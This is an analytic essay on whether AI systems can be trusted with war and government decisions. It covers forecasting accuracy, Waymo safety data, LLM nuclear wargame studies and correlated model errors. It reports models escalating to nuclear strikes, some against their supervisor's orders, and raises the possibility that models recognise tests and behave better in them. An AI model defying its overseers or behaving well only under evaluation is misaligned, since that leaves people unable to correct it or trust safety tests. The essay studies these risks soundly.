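The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on questions that resolve within months. Since the officials Friedman studied were much more overconfident than ordinary volunteers, an AI would very probably forecast such questions better than a typical official working alone. This is a strong reason for leaders to consult AI forecasts, but a much weaker reason to hand over their decisions, because a leader needs to know more than what is likely to happen.

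### What forecasting leaves out

Most benchmark questions ask whether something will happen, but a president deciding whether to send troops to a border needs to know what will happen if the troops go and if they don't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI had improved but was still behind the top superforecasters.

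A correct conditional forecast can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose war follows in 30 percent of crises in which a country sends troops, and in 10 percent of those in which it doesn't. That gap may exist because countries send troops mainly when war is already likely, and the troops might even prevent some wars. The president needs to know the effect of the choice itself, but no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. The institute is using a computer strategy game to try to measure how well forecasters predict such effects, since researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Success in a game would be encouraging, though people in a real crisis have more ways to surprise a forecaster.

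Accuracy on ordinary questions may also be a poor guide to accuracy on rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a war this year is 1 percent. A forecaster who says 1 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and one who says 5 percent has 0.0115. That difference would be hard to notice in an average over hundreds of questions, but the second forecaster has overstated the danger fivefold, which could be enough to make a frightened government strike first.

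Forecasters also struggle when the world changes quickly. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) points out that the probability of a single outcome is rarely enough to settle what decision-makers should do. They also need to know why the outcome is likely, what would change that and what the alternatives are. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, expects AI to help by answering many follow-up questions cheaply. But someone still has to choose which outcomes matter most, persuade allies and rivals, and keep a country's support when a good decision turns out badly.

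Harford adds that people benefit from making forecasts themselves. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. A cabinet that received a forecast from an AI instead of debating the question would miss arguments that might have changed its mind. Days of debate moved Kennedy away from air strikes on Cuba in 1962.

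Governments could learn much more about how their judgment compares with an AI's. Before a major decision, officials and an AI could separately record what they expect from each option, and reviewers could later score the forecasts for the option the government chose. This would replace guesses about leaders' accuracy with a record, though it wouldn't show what the rejected options would have led to. The obstacle is mostly institutional. Friedman's team needed only about twenty minutes to score each group of officials and give them feedback, but American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such data because it could expose their analysts to criticism.

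## Whether an AI's rate of catastrophic error can be measured

Scoring forecasts would soon give a government hundreds of results, but hardly any would be about catastrophes. Before letting an AI make decisions about war, the government would also need to know how often the AI would make a disastrous mistake. Self-driving cars are a good first example because their crashes are frequent enough to count.

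### How many miles are enough

About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. The exact form of the rule of three, used in reverse, gives the distance *n* that self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are no deadlier:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

This is the best-known result of *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), another RAND study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone can't show that cars are safe before they go on sale.

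The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles after one death and about 578 million after two. It would take 2.75 billion miles without a death to show that the cars cause at least 90 percent fewer deaths than human drivers. If the cars' death rate were close to the human one, measuring it to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur.

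These calculations ignore everything about a car except the miles it has driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop a car without precautions that already give some confidence in it, so the useful question is how much the miles add to that confidence. Suppose engineers think a car is either ten times as safe as people or no safer. It then drives 275 million miles without a death, which has a 74 percent chance of happening if the car is ten times as safe and a 5 percent chance if it is no safer. Engineers who were 50 percent confident that the car was ten times as safe should now be 94 percent confident, but those who started at 10 percent should be only 62 percent confident. The same record can therefore reasonably convince one regulator and leave another in serious doubt.

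### Waymo's record

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven about as far as the famous figure requires. Waymo (2026) reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its most detailed published comparison covers the first 170.7 million miles, up to December 2025, and counts every crash regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
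|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | 92 percent |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | 83 percent |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82 percent |

With data from another 50 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported a 94 percent reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries and an 82 percent reduction in each of the other two categories.

Waymo reports that its figures for human drivers come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same areas, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive most. Police never hear about an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo's researchers raised the human rate for "any reported injury." Without that correction, the reduction would be about 73 percent instead of 82. They did not correct the rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, which probably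 makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

No plausible adjustment would reverse the result for serious injuries. The robotaxis had about 3 such crashes in the 170.7 million miles, and people driving the same distance would have had about 38. Even allowing for chance, the human benchmark would have to be more than four times too high for the two rates to be equal.

Independent researchers have found a smaller advantage on a broader measure. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The robotaxis had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but in Austin they had more. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries. Both findings could be right, because they cover different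 years and the institute also counted crashes without injuries.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped, so the data don't cover other roads. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. For instance, a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine could cause a death without appearing in any crash statistics.

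Deaths are still too few to show on their own whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even zero deaths would not quite rule out the human rate with 95 percent confidence, and Waymo's record includes at least one. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but a count of deaths regardless of fault must include the crash. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 21 percent chance of at most one death over this distance.

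Even so, cars that seriously injure so few people probably also kill fewer than human drivers do. The main reason for caution is that the robotaxis' advantage over human drivers varies widely by type of crash. In the data to December 2025, they had 8 intersection crashes in which an airbag opened, compared with an expected 155 for human drivers. For head-on crashes, the figures were 6 and 7. If most deaths came from a type of crash that the cars avoid no better than people, the overall injury rate would make them look safer than they are.

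The total also combines miles driven on several versions of the software, and a new version could introduce a fault that affects the whole fleet at once. Miles driven on earlier versions are good evidence about the new one only if engineers know that the changes were harmless.

### Why war needs simulation

Showing that an AI is no more likely than human leaders to cause a nuclear war could take centuries. If human leaders run a 1 percent risk of nuclear war each year, an AI would need about 300 years in charge without a war to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its risk is no higher. If the human risk is 0.1 percent, it would need about 3,000 years. Counting serious alarms instead of years doesn't help much. If people would wrongly start a war in one of every 1,000 serious alarms, the AI would have to handle about 3,000 alarms without a mistake. At the rate of American alarms in 1979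 and 1980, that would take over 1,100 years.

A car company can speed up the test by putting thousands of cars on the road at once. When one crashes, the company can study the crash and fix the software. But a country has only one nuclear command, and a failed test could destroy the country.

A safer method would be to let the AI watch real warnings and record what it would have done, while people made the decisions. This is worth doing, and it would quickly expose an AI that would respond to every faulty sensor. But there would be few serious alarms, and if they were all false, the record would provide no evidence of how often the AI would miss a real attack. It also couldn't show how the AI handles the results of its own choices, such as an enemy's reaction after it puts bombers on alert.

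Car researchers can also use minor failures to estimate the rate of major ones. Human drivers would have had about 670 crashes with any injury for every 38 with serious injuries, so researchers can detect a change in the overall injury rate sooner. A government could also count an AI's small mistakes, such as misreading a sensor. But nobody knows whether an AI that makes few small mistakes in nuclear command also makes few catastrophic ones, because there have been no catastrophes to compare them with. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from simulated crises.

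### What AI systems do in war games

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that when the US military first replaced some human players in wargames with computer models, play became more "rational" but nuclear weapons appeared more often.

Much of the current debate began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put language models in charge of invented countries that could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Another model worked out the consequences. Every model escalated, and most occasionally took extreme actions. In one game, GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack on a neighbour because the neighbour had acquired nuclear weapons.

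Those models are now very old, but newer ones have also done badly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Models with stronger reasoning were no safer.

Neither study compared the models with people. Lamparth and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 214 national security experts, who played a wargame in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. They first recommended when an American naval force could fire and how it could use a new AI weapon, then responded after the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. Each model played the same game by simulating whole teams of experts.

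Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts. All three were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, so they weren't simply more aggressive. The discussions they wrote between team members were short and had almost no disagreement. Describing every member as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no measurable difference to the decisions, which is a serious flaw in something meant to imitate human teams.

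### The King's College games

The most widely reported recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In its 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

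| Model (14 games each) | Went as far as "limited nuclear use" or beyond | Went as far as threatening cities or beyond | Ended in all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 percent | 64 percent | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent (one game) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 percent | 36 percent | 14 percent (two games) |

These numbers are alarming, but they don't mean that the models fired nuclear weapons in most games. The first column counts any model that threatened to destroy cities, even if it fired nothing, because Payne's scale ranks that threat above limited nuclear use. The paper reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, but King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives that figure as the share of games with nuclear signalling or threats.

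The rules also encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme option gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Neither side lost points for killing civilians. A threat against cities earned its full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which Payne finds troubling, but conceding usually meant losing territory, and a person trying to win would have avoided it too.

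The instructions also encouraged striking first. In one scenario, each side was told that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation." If that were true, a first strike could be a reasonable choice.

Two of the three all-out wars resulted from accidents that Payne had built into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning" in one game and several tactical strikes in another, and the game turned both into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a blog post about the study, questions how Payne designed and interpreted this feature. Including accidents makes sense because real crises involve them, but any accident after a final warning led to all-out war, so the number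 of wars depended heavily on a probability that Payne had chosen.

Each model also played only fourteen games. Claude never started an all-out war, but a model that did so in 19 percent of games would still have a 5 percent chance of starting none in fourteen. Payne acknowledges that the sample is too small for firm conclusions on every point.

The most useful finding may be that GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when it faced a deadline. In games without a deadline, it went as far as limited nuclear use 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with one, it always went that far and won 75 percent of the time. Anyone who had tested it only in the games without deadlines would have thought it was cautious. The deadlines came with their own scenarios, however, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure alone caused the change.

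### One model, four different rates

Two studies from August 2026 included the same model. One of them, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the wording and the country that the model advised. Half of the scenarios were about escalation in a crisis. The researchers asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In its answers about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time and making nuclear threats 8 to 22 percent of the time.

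*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reported far more launches. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a strategy game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win, but didn't mention civilians or ethics.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it chose nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Touchent: a defenceless opponent and an instruction to win | Launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs |
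| Payne: games with a deadline | Reached limited nuclear use or beyond in every game |
| Payne: games without a deadline | Reached limited nuclear use or beyond in 17 percent |
| Jensen and colleagues: advice in a range of crises | Recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers |

Part of the gap exists because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single decisions. A model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in 33 percent of 20-turn games, if the turns were independent. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the opponents, goals and instructions.

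In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suggest that escalation depends mostly on the goals AI players are given. The two analysts work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They ran a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The AI players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players invent their own moves, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list, so they can't tell which difference between the studies mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out.

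Small changes, such as the language used, can affect a model's decisions as much as its goals do. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93 percent. But four of the nine models launched almost every time in any language. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real policies rather than a flaw in the models.

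An AI's rate of catastrophic error varies with the kind of crisis and the instructions it is given, so a test can't discover a single rate. Its overall rate depends on how often each kind of crisis occurs. Suppose an AI makes a catastrophic mistake in 0.1 percent of crises without a deadline and in 50 percent of those with one. If 1 percent of real crises have a deadline, its overall rate is about 0.6 percent, but if 10 percent do, its rate is about 5 percent. Nobody has data on enough real crises to know what share have a deadline.

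To reduce this uncertainty, a government should fix the model, the language and the instructions, and then test exactly that system, but it couldn't fix the content of the crisis reports. The models' answers also vary when nothing important changes. In tests by Jensen and colleagues that changed only the order of the options, all five answers to a question about escalation agreed just 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Consistency alone doesn't make a model safe either, since the most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often.

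### Games and real crises

An AI may behave differently if it can tell that a crisis isn't real. Touchent presented the launch decision as a move in a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. A model that looks safe when a question seems real can therefore look reckless in a game, in which case the game overstates the danger.

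The opposite error, in which tests understate the rate, would be worse. Suppose an AI recognises 95 percent of simulations and makes a catastrophic mistake in only 0.1 percent of those, because it has learned how to behave in tests. In the simulations it doesn't recognise, and in real crises, its rate is 2 percent. The tests would show an average rate of about 0.2 percent, a tenth of the true rate. There is little evidence on how often this happens in war games. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, reminding GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only pretending to be military leaders had no clear effect, but much newer models may be better at recognising tests.

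People also know that they are playing a game. In the Taiwan game, 94 percent of the human teams that began aggressively were aggressive again in the second round, as were 65 percent of those that began by calming things down. For GPT-4o, the figures were 100 and 86 percent. The model was somewhat more aggressive, but the human experts were often aggressive too. League and Dawson note that games push human players to act in a way that real life doesn't. When nothing happens, a leader who waited during a real crisis may be relieved, but a player may feel that they wasted their time.

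High escalation rates among AI players are weak evidence that AI is more dangerous than people, because Payne's games had no human players and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. A fair comparison would give people and AI the same crises, rules and information. It could still mislead if games make people more reckless than they would be in a real crisis but don't affect the AI, or the reverse.

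Some newer games put people and AI on opposite sides. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) set human players from NATO countries against an AI that controlled Russia. The AI opposed them effectively and put them under pressure. Such games could show whether an AI frightens people into escalating, which no game between two AIs can show.

Running more games won't remove a model's biases. League and Dawson explain that every copy has the same ones, so a thousand runs give a very precise answer that may still be wrong. In their games about the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened. A model that repeats history like this might handle simulations of famous nuclear alarms well but a new alarm badly. Researchers would normally check a simulation against real events, but there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

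*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests a more modest use for these games, helping leaders see where crises tend to run out of control. This is sensible because an idea from a game can be valuable even if nobody knows how likely it is, but it doesn't help a government that needs an error rate.

### Testing whether AI is no worse than people

Medical researchers use a standard method, the non-inferiority test, to test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. They choose the margin before the trial, measure how often each treatment fails, and calculate a range for the true difference in failure rates. The new treatment passes if even the worst end of that range is within the margin.

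A finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker. If an AI and a group of officers each handled 20 simulated alarms without a mistake, their results would be identical, but either could still have a true error rate of 14 percent.

The number of cases that each side must handle is roughly

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.842)² / d²

where *p* is the error rate of both and *d* is the margin. The other two numbers allow a 5 percent chance of passing an AI that is worse by the full margin, and give an AI that is exactly as good as people an 80 percent chance of passing. If caseworkers wrongly decide 10 percent of benefit claims and the margin is 2 percentage points, each side needs about 2,800 claims. A large agency could run that test in weeks.

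When disasters are rare, the margin by which an AI may do worse than people has to shrink along with the error rate. Suppose people make a catastrophic mistake in one of every million decisions. A margin of 1 percentage point would be far too wide, because an AI that made such mistakes 10,000 times as often could still pass after a few hundred clean trials. A regulator might reasonably insist that the AI's error rate be no more than 50 percent higher than the human rate. Testing this would require about 50 million decisions by people and another 50 million by the AI.

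The calculation gives a similar result for any rare event. With a margin of half the human error rate, the test needs enough decisions for people and AI each to make about 50 catastrophic mistakes. For nuclear war, that means about 50 wars started by each.

Comparing the AI with a fixed human rate, as Kalra and Paddock did for cars, takes far fewer trials. But the US road death rate is known quite precisely, while estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war differ so widely that an AI could pass against one estimate and fail badly against another.

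A government could still use simulations to run non-inferiority tests on mistakes that are common enough to count. It could give officers and an AI the same false alarms and compare how often each recommended a strike without checking a second sensor. If 280 officers each judged ten alarms, the test would have about as many cases as the benefits example, although answers from the same officer aren't fully independent. Jensen and colleagues want future researchers to put their scenarios to human experts, which would be a good first step.

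Passing a simulated test would be weak evidence of how an AI handles crises that the simulation leaves out. If an AI gets through a million simulated crises without a catastrophic mistake, its error rate in crises like those is almost certainly below 3 in a million. But if one real crisis in 1,000 is of a kind nobody thought to simulate, and the AI fails in half of those, its real error rate is at least 1 in 2,000, more than 160 times that limit.

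Simulations can show that an AI is unsafe much more easily than they can show that it is safe. If an AI recommends a nuclear strike in one of every 100 realistic simulations of a false alarm, a government has good reason to keep it away from launch decisions, even if nobody can say exactly how often it would fail in a real crisis.

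## Whether machine errors happen together

Even a perfectly measured error rate would not show whether an AI's errors happen one at a time or all at once. Suppose 100 leaders each make a similar decision in every round, and each errs 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average, one leader errs per round. More than five err in only about one round in 1,900, and the chance that all 100 err together is 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

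If 100 copies of one AI replace them, and the AI errs 0.5 percent of the time, the average falls to half an error per round. But copies of the same model that receive the same input make the same mistake, so on average all 100 fail together in one round out of 200 and none fail in the other 199.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how the harm adds up. If 100 simultaneous errors do as much harm as 100 separate ones, the AI halves the harm. But suppose each leader is a governor who has to decide whether to evacuate a region before a storm. If one governor wrongly waits, the region can borrow boats and doctors from its neighbours. If all 100 make that mistake on the same night, no region has any to spare, so each mistake does more harm.

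Correlated failure, in which several deciders make the same error because of a shared cause, can also reduce risk. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Suppose one needless launch by any of them would start a general war, and each leader has an independent 1 percent chance of ordering one in a severe crisis. The chance of war is then 8.6 percent. If nine copies of an AI with the same error rate replaced the leaders, and the copies always failed together, the chance would be 1 percent. Correlation therefore reduces risk when a single mistake does all the harm, but increases it when one decider is supposed to catch or make up for another's mistake. In practice most of this benefit would probably disappear, because the nine copies would rarely get the same input. American and Russian sensors, for example, detect different things.

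The figure of 1 in 200 also assumes that the inputs turn up by chance. An enemy who found an input that fools the AI could send it to every copy, while a trick that works on one human governor might not work on the other 99.

### Backups with a shared weakness

Engineers deal with the same problem when they install backups. If a cooling pump fails on 1 of every 1,000 occasions, two independent pumps should both fail on 1 in a million. But a flood, or a mistake that a technician makes on both pumps, can disable the pair at once. The beta-factor model, which the international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests, allows for this by assigning a share β of each pump's failures to causes that disable every pump. For two pumps that each fail with probability *p*,

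P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 10 percent, both pumps fail on about 1 in 10,000 occasions, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third identical pump would barely help, because the shared causes would disable it too. Risk studies of nuclear plants have found that shared causes are the main reason redundant systems fail.

Software designers once hoped to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write the same program. Knight and Leveson tested this approach in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities were given the same specification and separately wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran it on a million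 more.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 percent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on each of two tests, eight programs failed.

Programmers at different universities made some of the same mistakes. They had worked separately but found the same parts of the problem hard. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, but the results can differ in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

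Voting among three separate programs still made the system about 19 times as reliable as a single program. Based on the failure counts, one program picked at random failed on about 700 of the million tests, while at least two of three failed on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have made the system more than 600 times as reliable. Knight and Leveson warn that the experiment covered one problem and short programs, so the numbers may not carry over to large systems.

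### The same wrong answers

Language models have more in common than those students did, because companies train them on much the same text from the internet. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In a set of 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

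Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. They couldn't establish why the errors converge, but they showed that a model checking another tends to approve the mistakes it would have made itself, which is a problem for companies that use models this way. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, acting as judge, marked a smaller Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a rival Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 percent to 41.

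Asking several models helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of *n* models correlate at ρ (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical), averaging their answers reduces error as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. At that correlation, thirty models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that figure above 1.7.

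Larger models also tend to make errors together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about as much as the errors of several Google models correlated with one another. The errors of a leading model and a less accurate one with downloadable weights correlated at only 0.07.

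Voting can lower accuracy if the voters share misconceptions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a law test. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

Comparing models in pairs can also hide how often *all* of them fail. Suppose three models answer four questions, with all three wrong on the first and a different one wrong on each of the others. Every model is wrong half the time, and every pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as with independent errors. Yet all three fail together on a quarter of the questions, twice the rate expected from independent errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar gap among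 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 5.2 percent of a set of maths problems, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. They all failed on only 17 problems, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of these, because a wrong key makes every correct model look wrong.

Forecasts are closer to what leaders do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions to three models from 2024 and found that their errors correlated at 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the people answered different questions and because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so anything that surprises two forecasters pushes both errors the same way. Two people who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly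 correlated errors. Spiro also found hints that the models had inherited biases from people, which would make human approval a weaker check on them.

### A more accurate tool that leaves everyone worse off

A shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing goes wrong with it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can use either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

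In an example that uses a standard model of noisy rankings, three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either of two firms. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time.

| Who ranks the candidates | First firm's average hire | Second firm's average hire |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own evaluators | 124.1 | 124.1 |
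| The first firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 122.9 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 123.6 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and both end up worse off than before. If the algorithm ranks the wrong candidate first, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same faulty list. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it would have another chance to spot the best candidate.

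The loss here is only 0.4 percent, and it occurs only when the algorithm ranks the best candidate first about 59.3 to 60.5 percent of the time. A more accurate algorithm would benefit both firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that a shared algorithm doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

Averages can still hide what happens to particular people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were surely unqualified, and good evaluators would also agree to reject them. But an applicant whom the models wrongly reject has few other firms to try, and a claimant would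 be in a similar position if every government office assessed claims with similar models.

In government, the result applies most directly to allies who rely on each other for a different judgment. If two allied intelligence services use the same excellent model to choose which leads to follow, each may improve by its own standards, but both may overlook the same threat.

### Faults that reached every copy

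On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. The update referred to a 21st input value, but the company's software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed the computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

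CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand over several days. Macs and computers running Linux were unaffected.

Waymo's robotaxis have a very good overall safety record, but they have had faults that every car shared. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the American road safety regulator, traces one of these faults to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The new version changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then conclude that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. All 3,067 cars with the software had the defect. Police issued 12 citations, and nobody was hurt.

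Waymo finished correcting every car on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident, but this didn't end the problem completely. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five violations after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, although some of those cars may still have been waiting for the correction. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes another case from January 2026. A Waymo stopped and asked a remote worker whether there was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Six vehicles passed that bus in all, so human drivers made the same mistake.

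Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and sometimes to ask a person for confirmation. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but a spike in requests created a backlog and waiting cars added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that emergency staff waited 53 minutes on one call. San Francisco reported three events to California's regulator in which the cars directly affected the fire department's response.

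Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Requesting help from a person is a sensible precaution when one car needs it, but it fails when the whole fleet needs help at once. If 1,000 cars each request help once an hour, they send about 17 requests a minute, which 20 workers can handle if each answers one a minute. If every car requests help four times as often, about 2,800 requests are waiting after an hour. An army that relies on officers to check its AI's doubtful cases would have the same kind of backlog in the first hours of a war.

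### Errors that leaders share

The opening example is too favorable to human leaders, because their errors aren't independent either. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, intelligence services in several countries believed that Iraq had biological or chemical weapons. Their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because much of the evidence about mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making it up. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee partly blamed the error on "group think", the tendency of a close group to settle on one view and stop questioning it.

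The earlier evidence also contains signs of shared error. The officials in Friedman's survey mostly leaned towards believing whatever statement they were given. Almost all of Kennedy's advisers favoured air strikes on Cuba in 1962. In June 1980, one faulty chip sent false numbers to several American command posts. If a tenth of the leaders' errors in the opening example came from a shared cause, all 100 leaders would err together in one round out of 1,000. The AI would still do so five times as often, but the gap would be far smaller than if the leaders' errors were independent.

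The studies of language models don't show how much more similar models' errors are than people's, because none of them gives people the same questions and measures their errors in the same way. People might also make similar errors, since some questions are hard for everybody, as Knight and Leveson found with programmers.

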